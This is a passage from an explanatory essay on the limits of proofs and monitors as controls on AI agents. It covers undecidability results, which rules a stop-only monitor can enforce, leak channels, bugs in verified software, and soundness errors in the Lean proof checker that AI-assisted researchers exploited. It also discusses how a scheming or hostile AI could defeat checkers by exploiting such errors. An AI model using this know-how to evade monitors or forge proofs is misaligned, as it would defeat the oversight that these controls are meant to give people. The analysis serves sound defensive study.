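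The other way to get around the theorem is to refuse every program that lacks a proof of safety. The Linux operating system does this with certain programs that extend its core. A verifier admits the ones it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such a policy must give up.

Running a program can show that it performs a forbidden action, but no number of steps without a violation proves that it never will. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of checkable evidence can certify every safe program, and that any sound checker, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, fails to certify some safe program about as long as the checker itself. That program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as showing the program is safe, and performs the forbidden action if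 it finds any. A sound checker accepts no such evidence, so the program never performs the action and is therefore safe.

That program does nothing useful, so refusing it does no harm. The refusals that matter in practice come from crude checkers, and Pérez-Acle measured some of those too. The tests covered every possible machine of a very simple kind with three, four or five internal states. A rule that rejected any machine containing a forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. The equivalent rule for keeping a secret, which rejected any machine that published anything, accepted 35.3% and 10.9% respectively. A better checker could classify these toy machines exactly, so the results show only how quickly a crude rule rejects a larger share of safe machines as the number of states grows. With AI agents, crude rules block useful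 work, as Hempel and colleagues found with the strict version of Kairos.

Real computers have limited time and memory, and this removes undecidability. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) observes that checking every case settles any question about the behavior of a program with fixed limits on both. But the check can take a long time. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some program, so in the worst case an advance check is no faster than running the program in a sandbox. Franco and Gershenson find that judging an agent with fixed limits is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these problems.

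Making the checker more intelligent does not remove the limit either. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI that never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and that people accept as never making one. They construct a program that runs this AI on the program's own code, loops forever if the AI answers "always stops", and stops otherwise. The AI cannot answer "always stops", because that would make the answer false. But a person who accepts that the AI makes no false claims can easily prove that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan add that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough for many uses. Here too, the proof shows a failure on only one contrived program.

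### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A control that decides on each request as it arrives, like the payment program, doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next month. But this approach has its own limit, which *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established for monitors that observe the steps of a running system and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class.

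Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule has three features:

- Each run of the system keeps or breaks the rule by itself, whatever the system might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule has already done so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, summarized as "no bad thing happens". Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, and σ[..i] the first i steps of a run σ. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i] is in Γ. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a safety property may have nothing to do with danger, and a rule that prevents terrible harm may not be one.

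The definition sorts the rules that a company might want for its office agent:

| Rule | Can a monitor that only watches and stops enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no payment to an unlisted supplier | Yes | The bad event is a single request |
| The agent makes at most 20 payments a day | Yes | The monitor only needs to keep a count |
| The agent sends no email after opening the salary file | Yes | The monitor only needs to remember that the agent opened it |
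| The agent eventually pays every invoice | No | However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it |
| The agent pays every invoice within 30 days | No | Stopping the agent doesn't stop the calendar |
| No outsider can infer a salary | No | It depends on what outsiders would have seen if the salary had been different |

A monitor that can only stop an agent cannot enforce the rule about eventual payment, because it can never make the agent do anything. This is a gap in the strong claim, since not acting can also do harm. If the agent never pays the company's insurance premium, the cover lapses, even though every action the agent took was within the rules.

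The 30-day rule is a safety property, because on day 31 the agent has broken it for good. Schneider uses a similar deadline to show that even some safety properties are unenforceable, because the monitor must be able to prevent the bad event by stopping the system, and a deadline passes even when the system is stopped.

Schneider's result covers only monitors that watch a program and stop it. Later researchers proved that a monitor that can also add its own actions can enforce strictly more policies. For example, the payment program could pay any approved invoice that the agent had ignored for 25 days. But it would need a reliable way to tell which invoices are genuine, because an error would itself send out money. A company could also prove that an ordinary invoicing program without AI pays everything in its queue. But Pérez-Acle's theorem rules out a checker that confirms "always answers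 eventually" for every program that has this property.

Even for safety properties, Schneider assumes complete mediation and a monitor that the agent cannot tamper with. In the rule about the salary file, "email" has to cover every way the agent can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

An agent's gate today can closely resemble Schneider's monitor. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate takes the name of the tool the agent wants to use, the details of the request and the current state of a database, and returns "allow" or "reject". A rejected agent gets an explanation and may try something else. The important difference is that if the gate itself crashes, the surrounding software lets the request through to avoid blocking harmless work. That is reasonable for an experiment on whether agents complete their tasks,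 but a payment program built that way would approve any payment whenever its check crashed.

Schneider shows that two monitors running together enforce the rules of both, but Franco and Gershenson find that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. A company with several agents therefore needs rules about what they do together as well as rules for each one. The containment verification theorem described earlier has the same scope as a monitor, because its policy is a condition on each step.

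### Why leaks are harder to block than access

The rule about salaries is an example of an old problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Access controls can keep the program out of the customer's other files, but it needs access to the data it is working on, and it might pass that data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. Leaks are harder to notice than bad work, because a customer can see wrong results, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

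The office agent is in the same position if it runs payroll. It has to read the salary file, and it also writes to people outside the company. An access rule determines whether the agent may open the file, but not what it does with the contents.

Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak information. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended to carry information. Isolating the program completely would close them all, but Lampson called this "quite impractical" because the program could not then call any other program, even the operating system. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system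 of even moderate complexity.

That doubt was an expert's judgment, not a theorem. Lampson was fairly hopeful, arguing that a trustworthy operating system could enforce confinement and that a customer willing to accept a small leak might just limit its size. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to course slides from Purdue University, he found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, while closing covert channels carried an "unreasonable performance penalty".

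Lampson's optimism about legitimate channels does not carry over well to language models. He thought a suitably restricted form could reduce the information in a bill to a few bits, or a few tens of bits. An agent that writes ordinary emails can fit far more than that in every message.

None of this defines a leak precisely. Slides in Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* criticize an earlier access-control model for the same omission, because it described mechanisms to prevent illegal flows of information without defining the absence of such a flow. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied a definition, called noninterference. The research institute SRI explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees.

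Formally, the users are divided into a secret group H and a public group L. H does not interfere with L if, for every sequence w of inputs from both groups, L sees the same outputs after w as after w′, which is w with H's inputs deleted. Pérez-Acle uses a version for stored secrets, in which a program's published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos the program received.

The salary rule fails Schneider's test because this definition compares two runs. Suppose the agent emails a supplier the number 52,000, which is an employee's salary. The email may be a leak, or the number may be the price of a van that happens to cost the same. It is a leak if the email would have been different had the salary been 60,000, but a monitor observes only the run that happened. Reading the code cannot always settle the question, because Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm every program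 that keeps a secret, or every program that leaks one.

A company can still get the result it wants by enforcing a stricter rule. If the agent that writes to outsiders receives nothing that depends on the salary file, its emails cannot reveal a salary from that file. The company then needs another agent, or a person, to run the payroll. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks work this way, enforcing a rule that rules out leaks but also forbids harmless behavior.

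Noninterference can also be stricter than anyone wants. A company's total wage bill depends on every salary, so publishing it breaks the rule, even if the company has 500 employees and the total reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If the company has only one employee, the total is that person's salary. People have to decide which disclosures are acceptable, so the protection again depends on how well they choose the policy.

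A proof of noninterference also covers only what the outsider can observe in its model. Pérez-Acle's version leaves out how long a program takes to run, and so do the proofs about seL4, an operating-system core discussed in the next section.

### From "no general method" to "this control will fail"

Much of the overclaiming on this side comes from confusing the claim that every checker misjudges some program with the claim that some program defeats every checker. Rice's theorem implies only the first. The second is false because any given program is either safe or unsafe, so a useless checker that always gives the same answer will be right about it if that answer happens to be the correct one. Franco and Gershenson prove that no one method of certification covers every safe agent. They acknowledge that a certificate for one agent is a single proposition, which could have a proof, though the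 "Cannot Be Verified" in their title suggests otherwise.

It can be hard to tell whether even a single program is safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. But a proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe, and engineers rarely write payment checks whose behavior depends on an open problem in number theory.

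The theorems also do not establish how often checks fail. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length. Running them for 32 steps missed at most 0.2%, and 128 steps missed none. But when eight checkers were each given a program written to defeat them, seven gave the wrong verdict at every time limit tried. The eighth succeeded by running the program for the full time allowed.

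A scheming AI is more like the adversary than like a random program, so the good results on random programs offer little reassurance about it. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that people have good reason to feel safe running phone applications every day without any formal guarantee, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Still, the adversary in these proofs is less powerful than it seems, because it performs the forbidden action only if the checker approves it. If the checker refuses whenever it is unsure, its only error here is to reject a harmless program.

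So the theorems give good reason to reject certain promises without testing the product. A vendor cannot have a tool that approves all safe programs and no others, or a stop-only monitor that guarantees the agent will eventually do its work. No theorem of this kind could show that the office agent's payment program will let a bad payment through. To find out whether it will, somebody has to examine the program, the assumptions behind any proof about it, and the other ways the agent could move money.

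## Errors found in verified software and in proof checkers

Several groups have looked for errors in software after its developers had proved parts of it correct. They found errors almost every time, but hardly any were in code that a completed proof covered. Most were in the code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. Others were in specifications, in tools that reported success without checking anything, and in the programs that check proofs.

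### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) audited three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Distributed systems of this kind keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one fails. The servers must agree on the order of changes, even though messages can arrive late, twice or never, and any server can crash halfway through a task. They do so by following rules called a protocol, which programmers often implement incorrectly. All three systems had machine-checked proofs that their servers implemented the protocol correctly.

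The auditors read the code and the specifications, looked for assumptions that might be false, and tested them. They built a fuzzer, a tool that runs software under many unusual conditions. It duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short, and made the operating system return errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs that other people had reported in unverified systems.

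| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server discarded its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 | A test compared a value with something the program had just checked |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of work |

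Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and when that happened the server crashed. The proof was correct about how the server handles a complete request, but the unproved code sometimes passed along only part of one.

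Other bugs produced wrong answers. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open the file containing its saved state. If the operating system could not open the file, perhaps because it was briefly short of memory, the server treated the file as missing and answered as if the earlier operations had never happened. The office agent's payment program would have the same bug if it treated an unreadable payment record as empty and restarted the day's count from zero.

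Verdi also had a bug that let a client hide extra commands inside the text of a single command. This kind of error matters especially for AI agents, because the agent writes the text that the enforcement layer reads. A proved rule about payments is of little use if unproved code has already misread one payment request as two.

A proof can cover some of a function's behavior and leave out the rest. One Verdi crash happened inside a function that the tools had generated from verified code. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind asked for the missing entries, and the function ran out of memory while assembling them. The proof covered the list the function would return, but not how much memory it would need.

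The three bugs in the tools all affected IronFleet, whose developers used Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney later used for containment verification. IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and searched its output for a summary line. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed an ordinary summary followed by a warning, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something plainly false. The published version of IronFleet included mismatched files that caused such a crash. Fonseca and colleagues also found that interrupting Dafny on Linux or macOS made it report that the files had been verified. None of these errors was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs, and the developers fixed all three.

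One of the two specification bugs is debatable. IronFleet's servers recognized a repeated request and carried it out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered system still passed verification. In a payment program, a gap like that would let a later programmer introduce double payments, and the program would still pass verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they were proving, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The other bug was in a sample program for Chapar, where a test could never fail, much like the condition about an empty list in Moon and Varshney's experiment.

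### What the proofs had prevented

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because they are common in unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that companies use: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. After they removed minor reports, 555 bugs remained. Twelve of these were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

They attribute the difference to redundancy. A single mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified code, but a failure in proved code also requires an error in the specification or the prover that hides the programmer's mistake. Two matching errors are much less likely than one.

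The same figures show that a protocol proof covers little of a working system. Only about 2% of the 555 bugs were in protocols, while 230 were in the code that stores data on each machine and 160 were in management tools. The verified prototypes lacked many of the features in which these bugs occurred. The unverified systems were also larger, had far more users and were searched for bugs in a different way, so the auditors warn against comparing the two groups' bug totals.

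The bugs found were concentrated at the boundary partly because of where the auditors looked. They excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the provers, so they could hardly have found bugs there. But they searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none, which is informative, although three research prototypes are a small sample.

The boundary is also small enough to test. In these systems it was typically a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. This suggests that a company with a verified payment program should spend its testing budget on the code that reads requests, stores the count and communicates with the bank.

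### What the proofs about seL4 assume

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, have done more than most to state where their guarantee stops. Their proof connects a specification to the C code and, on some processors, to the finished binary program, so on those processors users don't have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The main assumptions are that:

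- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of startup code bring the system into the right initial state;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data;
- other devices either cannot write directly to the computer's memory or do not misuse that ability;
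- for the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers state that the last assumption is false. Their proof covers places inside the core where one program could store information for another, but not timing. They also mention a weaker spot in their treatment of memory, where they had to work out by hand which conditions to prove. The prover did not check that this list was complete, so readers have to trust the developers on that.

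The assumption about devices is easy to overlook. Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors normally write directly to memory. According to seL4's developers, their drivers must also be verified for the proof to still hold. If a company ran its payment program on seL4 with an unverified network driver, the kernel would be verified, but the driver could let the network card overwrite it.

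They see the list as an advantage, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small items instead of thousands of lines of code. This is a strong argument for verification, since a reviewer of an unproved operating system has to consider all of these problems as well as every possible mistake in the C code. They also advise people with doubts about the proof to worry about these assumptions first, because they consider an error in the prover much less likely to cause trouble.

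### Timing leaks and a gap above the core

Timing leaks arise because programs that share a processor also share its caches. One program's use of memory changes which data the cache holds, which changes how long another program takes to run. A program could use this to send signals to a program it has no permission to contact. An access rule would not stop it, because neither program touches the other's files or memory. Lampson's covert channels, described in the previous section, include leaks of this kind.

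Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work in 2026 to extend seL4's proofs to cover timing leaks. The operating system can prevent these leaks if it divides the shared hardware between programs, or if it clears the hardware and waits until a fixed time to start the next program. Earlier experiments by Qian Ge showed that this works when the hardware supports it. But the x86 processors and both Arm platforms that Ge tested had no instruction for clearing many of the relevant parts, so software could not prevent some of the leaks.

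Sison's group and researchers at ETH Zürich now have a processor with the missing features. It has an instruction that clears a core's state and then waits until a set time, and it lets the operating system divide the largest cache into parts that are cleared separately. The group is trying to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks on hardware with these features. A finished proof would be a major advance, but it would not apply to an ordinary server whose processor lacks them.

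Sison also describes a gap between seL4's proof and the programs built on it. The existing proof shows that seL4's C code follows a formal specification. Programmers who build on seL4 rely on its manual, which describes in English how seL4 responds to each request from a program. Nobody had proved that the formal specification implies those descriptions. The gap became apparent when researchers verified part of a library that runs on seL4 and had to assume that seL4 behaved as the manual describes.

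Requests that make a program wait are particularly hard, because the core may handle any number of other events before it wakes the program again. Sison reports that proofs for some initial cases are almost complete. Nothing suggests that seL4 behaves differently from its manual in these cases. But a developer who ran a verified payment program on a verified operating system could not yet join the two proofs and claim that they cover everything from the payment rule to the hardware.

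### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 two groups of specialists argued in public about what the word "verified" had promised. The argument concerned libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Cryptography suits verification well, because published standards define exactly what each algorithm should compute. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, nevertheless reports 13 vulnerabilities in the libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specification and proof code. (Kobeissi calls the company CE Labs.)

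Some of the nine had serious consequences. Code that mishandled byte order on certain processors caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, a counter could return to zero after reaching its maximum, so the library would reuse a number that must never repeat. With some ciphers, this lets an attacker recover or forge messages.

Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a week after Kobeissi's first publication. Bhargavan wrote that using verification does not make a library free of bugs, that libcrux was an early release, and that only some of its modules had proofs. Cryspen's code repositories recorded which ones. Users also had to trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. On this account, Cryspen had never claimed that the whole library was correct, so bugs in unproved parts did not contradict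 its claims.

Bhargavan also described the record of HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code and add about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. This account comes from a developer of the library, not an outside auditor. It still suggests that the proofs prevented many bugs, since the 1,800 unverified lines produced more of the known bugs than the 135,000 generated lines.

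Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far, and invited people to report any. Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, took up the invitation. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

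The first error is in how the specification rounds a division. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into *d* bits and later expands them. The standard defines the expansion of a value *y* as 3329·*y*/2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by adding half the divisor to the numerator, dividing, and discarding the remainder. The specification should therefore have added 2^(*d*−1), half of 2^*d*, but it added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and the correct amount for compression. With *d* = 1, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 832.

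The second error was a missing conversion in the specification of encryption, which as a result added two numbers in incompatible forms. In both cases, the program that users ran followed the standard correctly. The third error was a lemma, a smaller statement used in a larger proof. It stated that certain 12-bit values, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit into a single bit.

No working prover should accept that lemma, and apparently none had checked it. Symbolic Software found that the build accepted proofs in slow modules without checking them by default, and it found no automated process that changed this setting. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status. For the two specification errors, the build also skipped the proof that would have compared the program with the specification. That proof should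 have failed if anybody had tried to complete it, because the program and the specification disagreed. The incident is therefore at least as much a reason to run proofs as a reason not to rely on them.

Bhargavan had written that Cryspen runs verification on changes before merging them. If both that and Symbolic Software's findings are true, some of those runs must have accepted proofs without checking them. Bhargavan's statement about verified code came before the three errors were public. By June, Kobeissi had reported a fourth error, a wrong specification of multiplication in the digital signature standard ML-DSA. Several proofs about faster versions of the code had assumed that specification was correct.

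Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Symbolic Software offers security audits and Cryspen has customers for its verified code. Bhargavan was right that proofs about some modules do not guarantee the whole library, and most of the 13 vulnerabilities support this. Kobeissi was also right that users could not rely on the published status of each module. Symbolic Software also quotes Cryspen's marketing, which promised "the highest level of assurance". Customers could not tell from that phrase which modules lacked proofs. Bhargavan acknowledged the need for precision and wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation.

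In Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic library, both projects had the same types of failure but differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they checked the proofs automatically. A company buying a verified control for its office agent could therefore ask for a list of what the proofs leave out and the log of the last run that checked every proof.

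### A hundred million runs against lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, together with proofs about it in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, provided the file is smaller than about one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in 2026. The agent worked from a copy without the theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up after learning that the code had been proved correct.

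The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in total, and used other tools to detect memory errors. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code and two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems. That part did not check the size listed for a file's contents, so a tiny file could make the program request an impossible amount of memory and crash.

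The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. A very large size made an addition overflow, so the runtime allocated far too little memory for the data. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that time, so it could affect any Lean program that used the same function, however good its proofs were.

The 105 million runs are good evidence that lean-zip's own code is free of memory errors, although the round-trip theorem probably contributed little to this. Lean rules out most such errors even in programs without theorems. The runs are much weaker evidence that the program never returns wrong data, because the tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors. The theorem rules out wrong data for round trips, but it would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged, so a user also needs the other theorems about the compression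 format.

kirancodes compares the result with an earlier test of programs that translate C into machine code. As Fonseca and colleagues describe that test, it covered 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. According to kirancodes, none of those was in CompCert's proved optimization steps. The verified compiler still had bugs, because people had proved only part of it.

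### False proofs that Lean accepted

All of these guarantees depend on a program that checks proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on it most, because the program has to check proofs written by an AI that may be hostile. In 2026, people using AI systems found many errors in real proof checkers.

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. An error that makes a checker unsound is serious because every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who can prove one false statement can use it to "prove" anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. In March 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a false statement in Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant in which the Verdi and Chapar proofs were written.

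Release notes from Lean (2026) on July 22 announced a fix for an error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, the core of the proof checker, and such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept bad proofs. Lean's developers therefore recommend a separate tool, comparator, for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. This first error did not affect comparator.

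On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which mathematicians have long suspected is true, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof did not disprove this, because it worked only by exploiting an error in the kernel of the Lean proof checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the error. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers published a fix within an hour.

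The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. nanoda did not contain the mistake in Lean's kernel, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated mistake, and the false proof exploited both. nanoda's developers had fixed their mistake a week before anybody reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

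Lean's note on the fix recommends that anyone who must guard against malicious proofs also use the latest version of nanoda. Using two checkers is safer than using one, but an adversary can look for an error in each. The extra confidence from a second checker depends on how independent the two checkers' errors are, a statistical question covered in a later section.

### More errors after people started looking

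Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found more mistakes. The August 10 release listed five definite soundness errors, including the two from July, and one possible error. According to Lean's developers, two of the five also affected comparator. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes found in this search.

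On August 21 Lean released fixes for two more soundness errors in the kernel. One of them had allowed a false proof that a second checker, nanoda, also accepted, although the developers believed that a third, lean4lean, was unaffected. The same release fixed a memory error in the runtime that an attacker could have used to corrupt the official kernel. It also replaced an old version of a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in that version could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases.

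In September, the security company Trail of Bits presented an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. A valid Lean proof, which Anthropic produced with Claude, is more than 13 million lines long, so a very short one was bound to look suspicious. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a function outside Lean's kernel that cuts up text. The researchers found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

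None of this is a good reason to doubt proofs that people and AI systems produced honestly. Ordinary Lean proofs could not have triggered the July kernel errors, because Lean's normal front end would have rejected the malformed definitions. The attackers had to write programs that passed those definitions directly to the kernel. A mathematician, or an AI honestly trying to prove that the payment program keeps to its daily limit, would have no reason to do that and would be extremely unlikely to do it by accident.

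These errors matter much more for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because a hostile AGI would look for them. Models available in 2026 could already find them. Some people suggested restricting the special programs, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can bypass the front end and write proof files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject every bad proof by itself.

### Smaller kernels and kernels with proofs

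Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the design of kernels like Lean's. Paulson created Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the seL4 proofs, and acknowledges that people have found soundness errors in Isabelle too. Isabelle and related proof assistants start from a few basic principles and build more complicated things from them, such as recursive data structures. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such structures, and the July error that the Collatz proof exploited was in one of them.

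Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two related systems with very small kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Anderson similarly required in 1972 that a reference monitor be small enough for people to analyze completely. Paulson's advice is sensible for a safety-critical device, but much recent work on verified software and AI uses Lean, and translating it to HOL Light or HOL4 would take time.

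Paulson also doubted that separate checkers help, because he had never heard of one catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But over the next few weeks, nanoda caught the additional errors that de Moura reported on August 1 and some of those fixed later that month, though it missed one. All of these were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch an accidental error.

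The other remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024), part of a project by Mario Carneiro, presented a Lean checker written in Lean and proofs that parts of it were correct. That work had already uncovered one soundness error. However, the checker's code for data structures closely followed the official kernel and contained the same mistake that the Collatz proof exploited. The proofs did not yet cover that code, and de Moura writes that completing them would have revealed the mistake.

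By October, Lean had a checker with a finished proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the checker, a kernel called con-leche, and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one, provided that the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

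This removes programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of false proofs without slowing down checking. con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, with fewer instructions than the official kernel. The compiler and the runtime remain unproved, which is a much larger concern than the official kernel having checked the proof about con-leche. That check looks circular after the events of the summer, but a false proof would have had to exploit an error in the official kernel, and people can recheck the proof with other kernels.

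To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers and runtimes, so an error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to affect both. Lean now includes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others, inside a sandbox. However, de Moura writes that the current method does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

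Like the bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and lean-zip, the kernel errors were in unproved code. The official Lean kernel is written in C++ and has no proof, and its errors were of the kind ordinarily found in such code. Where people completed a proof and ran the check, auditors have found very little wrong with the program the proof covered. But its unproved parts limit how reliable an enforcement layer is, and the agent's requests reach those parts too.

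A drone that won't fly without a valid proof needs a proof checker on board, and a copy of Lean's official kernel from June 2026 would have needed several repairs by September. Every error discovered later remains open to attack if nobody can update the checker, but allowing updates makes the drone's safety depend also on the people who send them.

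## Accidents in which the rules were followed and the harm was not foreseen

A perfect proof checker would still accept a proof that a control obeys the wrong rule. Engineers know this problem from aircraft and spacecraft, where software has met its specification and people have still died or a mission has been lost. Accident investigators reconstruct such cases second by second, so their reports show in detail how a sensible rule can fail to cover a danger.

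### Nine seconds without brakes

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

An A320 has two ways to slow down after landing besides its wheel brakes. Spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise and destroy lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the software kept both locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers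 needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots (133 km/h) on both sides.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway, at 170 knots over the ground. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left landing gear did not register a landing for another nine seconds. By then the aircraft had travelled another 755 meters. Meanwhile, the pilot had tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work, and asked the other pilot for help.

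Spoilers put weight on an aircraft's wheels and help slow it down, but the software would release them only when there was already enough weight on the wheels. The aircraft therefore had to lose speed without them first. The investigators found no fault in the aircraft, but they found that the crew could not override the lock, even in an emergency.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that most discussion of such crashes is qualitative, so nobody can tell whether the computer's behavior was important. The official figures allow a rough estimate of how much the lock mattered. The aircraft slowed by an average of about 2.1 meters per second every second during the rollout. At that rate from the first touch, it would have stopped some 200 meters before the end of the runway, instead of leaving it at 72 knots. The estimate is generous, because it assumes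 that braking on a flooded runway works as well at the higher speed, but it suggests that the aircraft could have stopped in time without the nine-second delay.

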